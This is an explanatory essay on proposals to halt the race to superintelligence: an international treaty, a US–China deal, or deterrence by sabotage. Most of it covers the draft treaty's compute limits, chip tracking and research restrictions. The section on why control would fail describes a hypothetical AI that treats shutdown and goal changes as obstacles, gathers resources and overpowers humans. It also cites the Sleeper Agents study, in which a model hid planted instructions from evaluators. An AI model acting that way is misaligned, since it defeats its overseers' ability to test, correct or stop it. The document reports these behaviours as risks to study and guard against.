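# Halting the Race to Superintelligence: An International Treaty, a US–China Deal, or Deterrence by Mutual Sabotage

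## Superintelligence, the race to build it, and the four answers

Superintelligence is AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but many AI companies openly aim to. The leading ones are American and Chinese, and both governments regard the technology as a source of national power.

Two fears drive the argument over what to do. The first is that a misaligned AI system, one pursuing goals its developers and users did not intend, will be too capable for anyone to stop. The second is that a system will obey its owner and give that owner power over everyone else. Some of the people leading the race to build superintelligence share the first fear. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer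 Anthropic, of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for human civilization.

### Two meanings of one word

Definitions of superintelligence vary slightly. Scher and colleagues require superiority at all cognitive tasks, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, require it at "nearly all". The difference matters little, because a system far beyond any human at hacking, weapons design and persuasion would raise both fears even if it didn't surpass humans at some other tasks.

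The more important distinction is between superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which performs at human level across all cognitive domains. An AGI could do a good engineer's job, and its owner could run many copies of it, but a superintelligence could do things that no team of engineers can. Scher and colleagues expect AGI to come first, and they want development to stop before then because an AGI able to do AI research could go on to build superintelligence.

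"Frontier AI" refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and to the work of building their successors. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) says today's best systems are nowhere near superintelligence. That is a trade journalist's judgement, and no accepted test measures the remaining distance. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how long it would take to get from current frontier models to superintelligence.

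The term has had a second meaning in Washington since 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order's definition of the new term, which is the one existing federal law uses for AI. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that humans set, so even a film recommender qualifies. The order also asks the president's science adviser to propose a definition for Congress to enact, so the official meaning may change again.

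After their summit in late September, the United States and China agreed to hold talks that the American side calls the U.S.–China Super Intelligence Dialogue. That name could describe talks about any kind of AI, not only superintelligence. Experts who spoke to VOA, the American state broadcaster, expected something modest, perhaps a way for each government to notify the other of dangerous incidents.

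### How companies build a frontier model

Engineers build an AI model by setting up a network with hundreds of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In a computation called a training run, an automated process repeatedly changes the weights to improve the network's outputs. Because this process sets the weights, rather than a designer, nobody can tell from them why the model made a particular choice, and nobody can set its goals directly. Much of the worry about misalignment comes from these two limits.

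A frontier training run takes thousands of specialised chips, housed in data centres. Its scale is usually measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, the chip commonly used as a unit for counting computing capacity, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 percent of that peak, one H100 would need close to 1,700 years to train GPT-4, and 20,000 of them would need a month. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, is more than twenty times larger, though Epoch marks it as speculative.

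Besides chips, AI advances through algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let a developer reach the same capability with less computation. In Epoch's data, GPT-4 scores about 126 on the Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, scores 139 and took roughly a fifth as much computation to train. Part of that gain comes from R1 working through a problem at length before it answers, which shifts some of the computation from training to use.

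Inference means running a finished model, whether to answer one question or to power an AI agent through a long task. Chips that train models can also run them, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) lists research as a further use of the same stock. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while the chips' combined peak arithmetic speed grew 2.6-fold, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The 4.6-fold figure is based on modelled potential, and when Epoch checked one leading chip against a real model, the chip delivered about half of what Epoch's index predicted.

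Training produces a file of weights, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, which makes their models "open-weight", while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs private.

### Who is ahead, and by how much

The American contenders are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI). The best-known Chinese contenders are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI with its Kimi models, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) with GLM, and Alibaba with Qwen, but the list keeps changing. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American labs with a changing group of dozens in China. All other countries are far behind these two, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

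Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones range from almost nothing to most of a year. Every frontier model on Epoch's index since 2023 has been American, and in data through December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind.

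Some headlines suggest that the American lead has nearly vanished. Stanford University's AI Index put the best American model just 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026, according to The News International's *US China AI gap hits near zero, Stanford report shows*. Bloomberg Intelligence put the lead at 3 percent in October, based on scores of 83.4 and 81.1 on a benchmark called LiveBench, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. These figures conflict with the others less than they seem to, because they measure differences in score rather than time. On a test that both models nearly ace, a long lag can amount to only a few points. In CAISI's own evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 percent on one mathematics contest against 99 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but on a programming test that CAISI keeps private, the scores were 44 and 78.

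Private tests are probably the better guide, since no developer can prepare for them. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as two-month-old American models. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that the Norwegian researcher Håvard Tveit Ihle found the same pattern across Chinese models, which lagged by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten on private ones. He suspects that Chinese labs tailor their models to the public tests, possibly without meaning to.

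The standings also swing with each release. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by September, in the ranking used by The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Even in July its strength was uneven. In a joint British and American test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached on average step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, while the best American models got past step 28.

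By late November the American lead seemed to be widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on a widely used index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, and suggests that the gap could reach nine months. It relies partly on an Epoch estimate of six to seven months, which it treats as general, but Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* makes clear that the estimate covers only cyber skills. Seven to nine months is a fair reading of the evidence as a whole. A major limitation is that all these comparisons use models the companies have released or announced, and what each side is running internally is unknown.

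The American lead over China is much larger in hardware. The world's stock of AI chips had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investors' newsletter, cites Epoch's estimate that 72 percent of new computing power went to the United States between 2022 and June 2026, and less than 10 percent to China. In the first half of 2026 the American share was 78 percent. China received 18 percent of the chips by number, but they were less powerful.

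Ownership of AI computing power is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The American company Nvidia has over 80 percent of the market for AI chips, according to MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026). Nvidia designs its chips but outsources manufacturing, chiefly to TSMC of Taiwan, an island that Beijing claims as its own. Hendrycks and colleagues call Taiwan central to AI chip production and compare the strategic importance of chips to that of uranium in the nuclear age. Anyone who wants to limit AI or cripple a rival's project will look at this supply chain early.

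China stays within a year of the frontier with less than a seventh of America's new computing power. Good engineering and the rapid spread of methods explain some of this. In September 2026, American security agencies also accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Several leading Chinese labs deny that their progress rests on it. If the agencies are right, part of China's position depends on American labs continuing to advance, and China would slow down if they did. Scher and colleagues do not assume such a slowdown. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that under a deal between the two countries alone, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

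All these intervals assume that humans keep doing the research, but AI may take over much of it. Progress in algorithms now depends on a limited number of skilled people. An AI system that could do their work would run around the clock, in as many copies as the chips allowed, and the improvements it found would go into a better AI researcher. Scher and colleagues describe a feedback loop that could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years, and they cite independent experts whose median estimates for when the research will be fully automated range from 2028 to 2033. The loop might be slower, since experiments take chips and time no matter how many researchers design them. But if it is anywhere near that fast, an eight-month lead could cover most of the distance from human-level AI to superintelligence, and governments that waited for the loop to start before negotiating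 would have very little time.

### Four answers

An enforced international halt would stop the development of more capable general AI everywhere but leave existing systems in use. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California have drafted an agreement for such a halt because they think nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence.

A US–China deal, or an agreed slowdown, would first bind the two countries leading the race, and would require less of them than an international treaty. Its supporters hope that two wary governments could agree on limits that gain time for safety work.

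Deterrence relies on the threat that if a state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project by cyberattack or, at the extreme, by striking its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and believe it already describes the situation of the great powers.

Staying ahead without binding limits means that the United States protects its lead in chips and models and rejects any treaty that could end that lead. Supporters prefer American control of superintelligence to Chinese control, and they doubt that Beijing would honour a limit.

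Much of the disagreement is about whether the race is worth winning. If a superintelligence would escape the control of whoever built it, there would be no advantage in building it first, but if its builders could control it, coming second might be intolerable. Each side must also be able to verify any limit, and limits on chips are much easier to verify than limits on ideas. The case for deterrence depends on whether the threat of sabotage would hold rivals back or lead them to hide their projects and strike early. Any negotiated limit needs governments that will accept it and keep to it even when they think they are a few months from winning.

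## The case for an international halt

Supporters of an international halt think nobody can win the race to superintelligence, because whoever built it would lose control of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made this case to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect human extinction if anybody builds superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's. They propose a long global ban on advanced AI development, summarised in *Resources for Chapter 13* on the book's website.

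### Why control would fail

MIRI's *The Problem* begins its argument with how far an AI system could surpass people. In narrow fields, computers have rarely stayed near human level for long. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without any record of human games and surpassed every human player in three days. MIRI suggests picturing a superintelligence, at a minimum, as a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. They would do almost two centuries of thinking in a week. They would still have to wait for experiments, but MIRI expects them to plan carefully and need few.

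Ability becomes dangerous when combined with a goal. A system that can finish long, difficult projects has to keep working around obstacles, much as the chess program Stockfish changes its plans after every move but keeps playing to win. People who try to shut the system down or change its goal are obstacles too. Resources and influence help with almost any goal, so the system would tend to acquire them. MIRI therefore expects a superintelligence with the wrong goal to come into conflict with humans and defeat them, as Stockfish does at chess, even if it has nothing like hatred or a survival instinct.

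Avoiding this would require alignment, which MIRI thinks present methods cannot reliably achieve. Training rewards good outputs, but many different internal goals could produce them. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but left them with a taste for sugar and fat. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Similarly, an AI system could acquire a goal that matches its developers' intentions during training but departs from them once the system has more options.

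Testing might not reveal the problem, because a system with the wrong goal would have reason to behave well until it was powerful enough to do otherwise. MIRI cites Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiment of January 2024, in which a model trained to follow secret instructions kept them hidden during evaluations. The experiment shows that a model can conceal a goal, but because researchers planted the instructions, it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces a hidden one. MIRI also worries that developers couldn't learn from their mistakes. Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing it, but the first serious failure of a superintelligence might kill everyone.

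That failure would harm everyone, wherever it happened. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, contrasts superintelligence with nuclear weapons, which give their owner an advantage over opponents, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner along with everybody else. If that is right, no government should want one or feel safer because a friendly democracy is building it.

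A halt would therefore have to cover every country, or the next developer in line would carry on. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement describes the race as a coordination problem. No state gains from a machine that goes rogue, but AI has real benefits and no state wants to fall behind its rivals.

The argument depends most on its claim about present methods. If developers could give a superintelligence the goals they intended, the case for a worldwide stop would need other grounds. The claim is hard to test because no superintelligence exists. A review of the book in Lawfare lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system appears. A critic with a hopeful answer to any one of these can reject the claim that extinction is nearly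 certain. To reject the halt, the critic must also show that the remaining risk is small enough to accept or that a halt would not reduce it.

### Ten percent or ninety

MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments intervene soon. Scher and colleagues, at the same institute, base their case on only a 10 percent chance, which they say many experts consider about right. Even a 10 percent chance means an expected loss of about 800 million lives, more than any war has killed. Scher and colleagues point out that governments impose strict rules on the nuclear industry to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) goes further and argues that it would be foolish to ignore the warnings even if one thinks they are probably unfounded.

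The philosopher Nick Bostrom objects that this leaves out the harm of not building superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure most of what kills them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 through medicine that kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability *x*, it still raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent.

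The 97 percent figure depends heavily on the assumption that people would live for 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the acceptable risk would fall to 33 percent, which is still well above 10 percent. Because the model counts only expected years of life, it also has the ugly implication that killing 96 percent of people for certain would be acceptable if the other 4 percent could then live for 1,400 years. The model also compares launching now with never launching, whereas MIRI wants to wait until the technology is safe.

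Bostrom's next model does allow for waiting, and it is a better test of the 10 percent argument. Each year of delay gives safety research time to lower the risk, but people keep dying of other causes. On Bostrom's assumptions, those causes would kill about a tenth of the people now alive in a little over four years. A halt longer than that would do them more harm than a 10 percent risk of extinction, even if it removed the risk completely. These assumptions overstate how quickly people die, since 170,000 deaths a day amount to less than 1 percent of the world's population a year. At the real rate, a 10 percent risk could justify a halt of up to about 14 years. A 90 percent risk would justify waiting about a century on Bostrom's assumptions.

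So a 10 percent risk does not justify a halt of several decades if only people now alive count, but it can if future generations count too, because extinction would prevent all of them from living and a delay would not. Bostrom leaves future generations out of this paper, but he notes that his 2003 work found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today needs a risk estimate closer to MIRI's 90 percent to support the halt Scher and colleagues propose.

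Either way, the benefit of a halt depends on how well it works. Scher and colleagues admit that a secret project might build superintelligence despite an agreement, so a halt would reduce the risk by less than the full 10 percent.

### Less drastic plans

Many people who accept the danger would rather continue for now and stop when AI systems become threatening. Scher compares this to driving towards a cliff in fog, since nobody can predict how much training it takes to produce a dangerous ability. In *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that development could get out of control quietly inside one laboratory once AI can automate AI research. They add that chimpanzee brains are very similar to human ones apart from being about a quarter of the size, so someone who could compare only the brains would struggle to tell which species would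 walk on the Moon.

Waiting would also make a halt harder to enforce, because chips spread to more owners and governments may start building secret data centres. Once somebody has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm, inspectors have to control how people use chips as well as what they train on them. That stage may be close. Scher said in August 2025 that nobody, to his knowledge, had trained a dangerous model. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wrote in Persuasion in June 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from wide release that April because of the model's skill at cyberattacks.

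A weakness of the fog argument is that it applies at any date. It was just as strong in 2023, when a halt would have meant losing three years of useful AI without averting a catastrophe. The argument shows that a margin of safety is needed, but not how wide it should be.

MIRI's most urgent request is that states build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down frontier AI development if they decide to. A cautious government could accept this more easily than a halt. Malo Bourgon of MIRI told a Canadian parliamentary committee (proceedings on openparliament.ca) that the political will for a halt does not exist yet but that countries need to have the option. Anyone who sincerely intends to pause later should want this option too.

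AI companies hope instead that AI systems will do the alignment research. OpenAI set up a team for this and later disbanded it. Scher and colleagues describe the idea as a key focus of alignment work at Anthropic, but object that early AGI may not be capable enough to solve the problem quickly, and that a more capable system would be more dangerous if it was misaligned. Developers would need to trust the system or find a way to get honest work out of one they didn't trust. MIRI adds that few people could tell a real solution from one that only seems plausible.

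This objection assumes that no AI system will be both capable enough to help a great deal and weak enough to supervise. Scher and colleagues offer little evidence for this assumption. They concede that the plan might work if companies had a detailed version and were much more cautious than they are today, but they argue that nobody should risk humanity on it.

Another plan is to build defences, which is how societies manage most dangerous technologies. Scher and colleagues reply that attack sometimes takes far fewer resources than defence, possibly including attacks with biological weapons. Defences that would eventually work may also come too late. It may be possible to secure all critical computer systems against AI, but attackers could have capable models before anybody finishes doing so. A superintelligence might also invent weapons that nobody has thought to defend against. These are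 good reasons not to rely on defences alone, but weaker reasons to halt AI at today's level, because better defences might make somewhat more capable systems safe to build.

Scher and colleagues grant that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. They want an agreement that could last for decades because nobody knows how long alignment will take, and because governments could end a long halt early if the work went well. MIRI thinks alignment could take several generations of researchers. A pause by one country would be even shorter, because it would end when rivals caught up. *Stop AI Now*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that nobody yet knows what researchers would need to work out during such a pause.

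Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argued in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023, revised in 2025 as *Keep the Future Human*) that humanity can always choose to develop superhuman systems later if some benefits turn out to require them. The argument is sound for humanity as a whole, but not for the people who would die before those benefits arrived.

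A long halt would also be temporary. The book's website acknowledges that monitoring cannot last forever and that humanity will need another solution. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest making humans smarter, and according to Bostrom they envision a team of genetically engineered geniuses guiding the world through the transition. Readers who find that far-fetched still have to say what should be done during the halt to make superintelligence safe by its end.

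### Who wants a halt, and why

Many people who want a prohibition do not share MIRI's near-certainty of extinction. The best-known appeal is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead.

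The petition had hundreds of initial signatories. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, President Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, and several religious leaders. By 26 July 2026, 71,390 people had signed, including 5,000 through the campaign group Ekō.

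These signatories have agreed to much less than MIRI's treaty would require, since the Statement has no chip limits or inspections. Stuart Russell, a signatory who wrote a standard AI textbook, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. But experts disagree so much about safety that the first condition could keep a prohibition in force for decades, and the Statement doesn't specify who would decide when it is met.

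MIRI's own motive is fear of misalignment, but Scher and colleagues also appeal to people who don't share that fear. They warn that if a superintelligence did obey its owner, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. MIRI doubts that anyone could control a superintelligence, but a halt would address both fears because it would prevent anyone from building one.

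Others worry about war or national security. Scher and colleagues warn that AI could undermine the deterrence that keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other and tempt a state to strike first. MIRI also expects that states may attack a rival close to superintelligence, and presents the treaty as a way to stop such a project without war. Miotti argues that a system able to overpower any country's security forces threatens the country that builds it as much as that country's enemies. He wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then work for an international prohibition.

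Some advocates of a halt also worry about jobs. Stop AI, a civil resistance group, cites mass job loss alongside extinction and wants a permanent ban on AGI, so it would not lift the ban even if researchers solved alignment. Aguirre objects to AI that companies design to replace people, and says the public wants powerful tools for science and medicine instead.

These supporters would disagree about when to end a halt. Reliable alignment would satisfy people who fear only misalignment, but it would alarm those who fear that a few owners will gain too much power, and it would not protect jobs. Scher and colleagues suggest that the halt might end once alignment research has succeeded for years and experts agree that its methods work, provided there are also strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build the first systems. They would let governments add conditions on unemployment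 and the concentration of power, which would enlarge the coalition but prolong the halt.

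## What a halt agreement would require

The most detailed plan for a halt is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. Each of its fifteen articles comes with notes on the reasoning behind it and on older treaties with similar provisions. Scher and colleagues offer the text as an illustration, call its numbers guesses, and expect real negotiators to change much of it. The draft still shows most clearly what states would have to do, and give up, to be confident that nobody was building superintelligence.

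In Article I, each member promises that it "does not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence". It would be hard to prove that a particular project was aimed at superintelligence, so under Article II any unauthorised AI development beyond the agreed limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A harmless reason for crossing a limit would be no excuse, so it matters a great deal where the limits are and who can change them.

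### Who would be in charge

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It would appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, whose staff would coordinate monitoring and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency the head could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Other countries could join and suggest amendments but would have no vote. Scher and colleagues defend this on the grounds that the United States and China lead in AI, and they say the Council could add members later.

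Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status complicates its membership in a halt agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's relationship to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear facilities.

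The Council acts only by consensus, so neither power could use it against the other. This matters most for challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. Scher and colleagues took the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention and would give the host country 24 hours to open the site. But the Council would have to agree to each inspection, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. A ruling that either of them had broken the agreement would presumably need the accused country's vote. To make up for this, both countries would also use their intelligence agencies to verify compliance themselves, and the Technical Body would have to give both of them everything it learned.

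*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead has a council of 15 countries, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. A majority can approve an inspection. No country could protect itself with a veto, but the other members could vote to limit American and Chinese industry over both countries' objections. Washington and Beijing would probably prefer the two-member Council because it can't compel them to do anything.

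### What developers could still train

Article IV divides training runs by size. Runs of less than 10²² FLOP would need no permission, and runs of more than 10²⁴ FLOP would be banned. Between those limits, a developer would have to report its code, its data and the expected amount of computation, and use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing before it began. An American company would therefore need a Chinese official's approval, and vice versa, to train a model with as little as one two-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The Technical Body could later order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

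The upper limit is well below the compute used to train frontier models. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit, and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. GPT-4, which is more than three years old, took about twenty times the limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. They set it low because better methods will make future models trained with the same compute more capable, and because they wanted a margin for the uncertainty that Scher compares to driving in fog. They would prefer to limit abilities directly, but that uncertainty rules it out.

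Arms-control treaties have used numerical limits before. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits so far below the naval powers' existing fleets that they had to scrap dozens of large warships. The AI draft is less demanding than the Washington treaty because nobody would have to scrap an existing model.

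The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues could hardly ban existing models, because developers have published the weights of many of them and inspectors could not track down every copy. But any further training of an existing model would count as post-training, which the agreement limits to 10²³ FLOP. Otherwise, a company could keep improving a model from before the agreement.

Plenty of AI work would remain legal. The draft encourages systems for specific purposes, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, as long as they don't advance general abilities. The Technical Body could let some safe projects, such as self-driving cars, exceed even the 10²⁴ limit under supervision. People who use a chatbot at work could keep using it, but a much more capable one would probably not replace it.

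### The sixteen-chip limit

These limits would do little if developers could train models on chips that nobody knew about. Under Article V, any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would have to declare their chips.

The figure of 16 is based on how long an illegal training run would take. One H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, the format the draft uses to define an H100-equivalent. Sixteen of them running at 40 percent of that peak perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second (16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4). Someone with a private cluster of this size could therefore reach 10²² FLOP and break the reporting rule in about 18 days, but would have to keep a run secret for about five years to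 reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the outright ban applies. Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years because they assume 50 percent of the peak and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast.

The safety margin is much smaller for post-training. Sixteen chips would reach the 10²³ FLOP limit in about six months at 40 percent of the 16-bit peak, or in about ten weeks on Scher and colleagues' assumptions. A small group could therefore train a strong open-weight model past the legal limit without owning enough chips to have to declare them. Article V forbids this, but inspectors would not monitor such small clusters. Scher and colleagues say the threshold for declaring chips might have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents, although smaller clusters are harder to find.

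### Finding and watching the chips

The agreement would require states to locate nearly all of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues rejected tracking only new chips, which will soon outnumber the old ones, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total. Appendix D of the draft sets out a schedule that starts with the largest clusters.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registering it |
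|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

An owner who started training on the first day could cross the 10²⁴ limit at about the deadline for all but the largest clusters. The largest could cross it within hours, so authorities would need to know where they were beforehand. The schedule also conflicts with Article V, which gives states only 120 days to find and declare every cluster above the sixteen-chip limit. For the smallest clusters, the two-year figure is probably more realistic.

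Large data centres are easy to find. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, and a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much electricity as a small city. Satellites can detect the transmission lines and the waste heat. Aluminium smelters also use a lot of power, so inspectors might visit all of them to check that nobody had turned one into a secret data centre. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents.

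Below that size, the search would look more like police work. Owners would have to report their clusters. Investigators would compare the reports with the sales records of chip makers and server companies, and interview the technicians who build and cool data centres. Governments could buy chips from their owners, and police could pose as dealers to catch illegal traders. Sales records alone would miss many chips, since Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

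Chips hidden by a government would be harder to find, because each country's own authorities would do most of the searching on its territory. To find them, the draft relies on foreign intelligence and whistleblowers. Members would have to protect anyone who reported a secret project and offer asylum to that person's family. China would thus promise to shelter American engineers who exposed a hidden American data centre, and the United States would make the same promise to Chinese engineers. Scher and colleagues note that the NPT has no such protection.

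Companies would keep ownership of their chips. Large data centres could stay where they were once inspectors had installed monitoring equipment. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move them to a secure facility and use them remotely. Under Article VII, inspectors could film the chips, measure their power use and rerun some of the declared computations to check the owner's account. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, because training by today's methods needs much faster connections than inference. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off. The promise that people could keep using existing AI therefore depends on these checks working.

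Members would track new chips from the factory onwards. The industry is concentrated enough to make this practical, since TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. Scher and colleagues cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 as a precedent. It allowed inspectors to monitor the exits of former missile factories and weigh or x-ray departing vehicles. Chips are harder to check because nobody can tell what a chip can do from the outside.

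The Council could also cap chip production to stop countries from stockpiling chips. A large stockpile shortens breakout time, which is how long a state would need to build the forbidden AI once it decided to break the agreement. Scher and colleagues considered a stricter plan to dismantle existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because people would lose the benefits of existing AI. Because existing chips would remain, a country could break the agreement using data centres it already had, and other governments would have much less time to react.

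### Restricting research

Limits on chips would not stop algorithmic progress, so Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on ways to spread training over many small sites, and on better designs and manufacturing methods for AI chips. The Technical Body would either prohibit a line of research or allow it under supervision. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work.

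The approved list of training methods would help enforce this ban. Inspectors would check the list before every supervised run, and a method they didn't recognise would be evidence that someone had done restricted research. The list would also give the Technical Body a good deal of power over what companies and universities could try.

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that the ban is practical because so few people can advance frontier AI. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be essential. American and Chinese officials could interview them, keep track of where they work and place auditors in former AI laboratories. Watching everyone with relevant skills would be much harder, since about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences.

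The main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. The courts have not settled whether the Constitution allows this. The government sued in 1979 to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on publishing AI research would probably face the same constitutional challenge. The draft also borrows from the International Science and Technology Center, which gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work after the Cold War so that they would not sell their skills. This approach seems kinder to the several thousand people whose careers the agreement would end, and it may also be more effective.

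A few people developing a new kind of AI on ordinary computers would be very hard to detect, as Scher and colleagues admit. The version on the book's website is meant to address this by restricting all research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning, and anything that makes AI more efficient to develop or use. The November draft restricts only work that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification. Scientists would find this easier to accept, but officials would have to decide what counts as a material advance in a field where useful discoveries are often unexpected.

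### Non-members and rule-breakers

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the agreement. They would also need authorisation to export advanced non-AI chips, including the processors in modern phones. Scher and colleagues compare these controls to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which governments restrict nuclear exports. A non-member could still rent computing power in a member country, where inspectors could see how it was being used. Countries would have a strong incentive to join, but they would be joining under pressure and accepting rules written by the two governments with votes.

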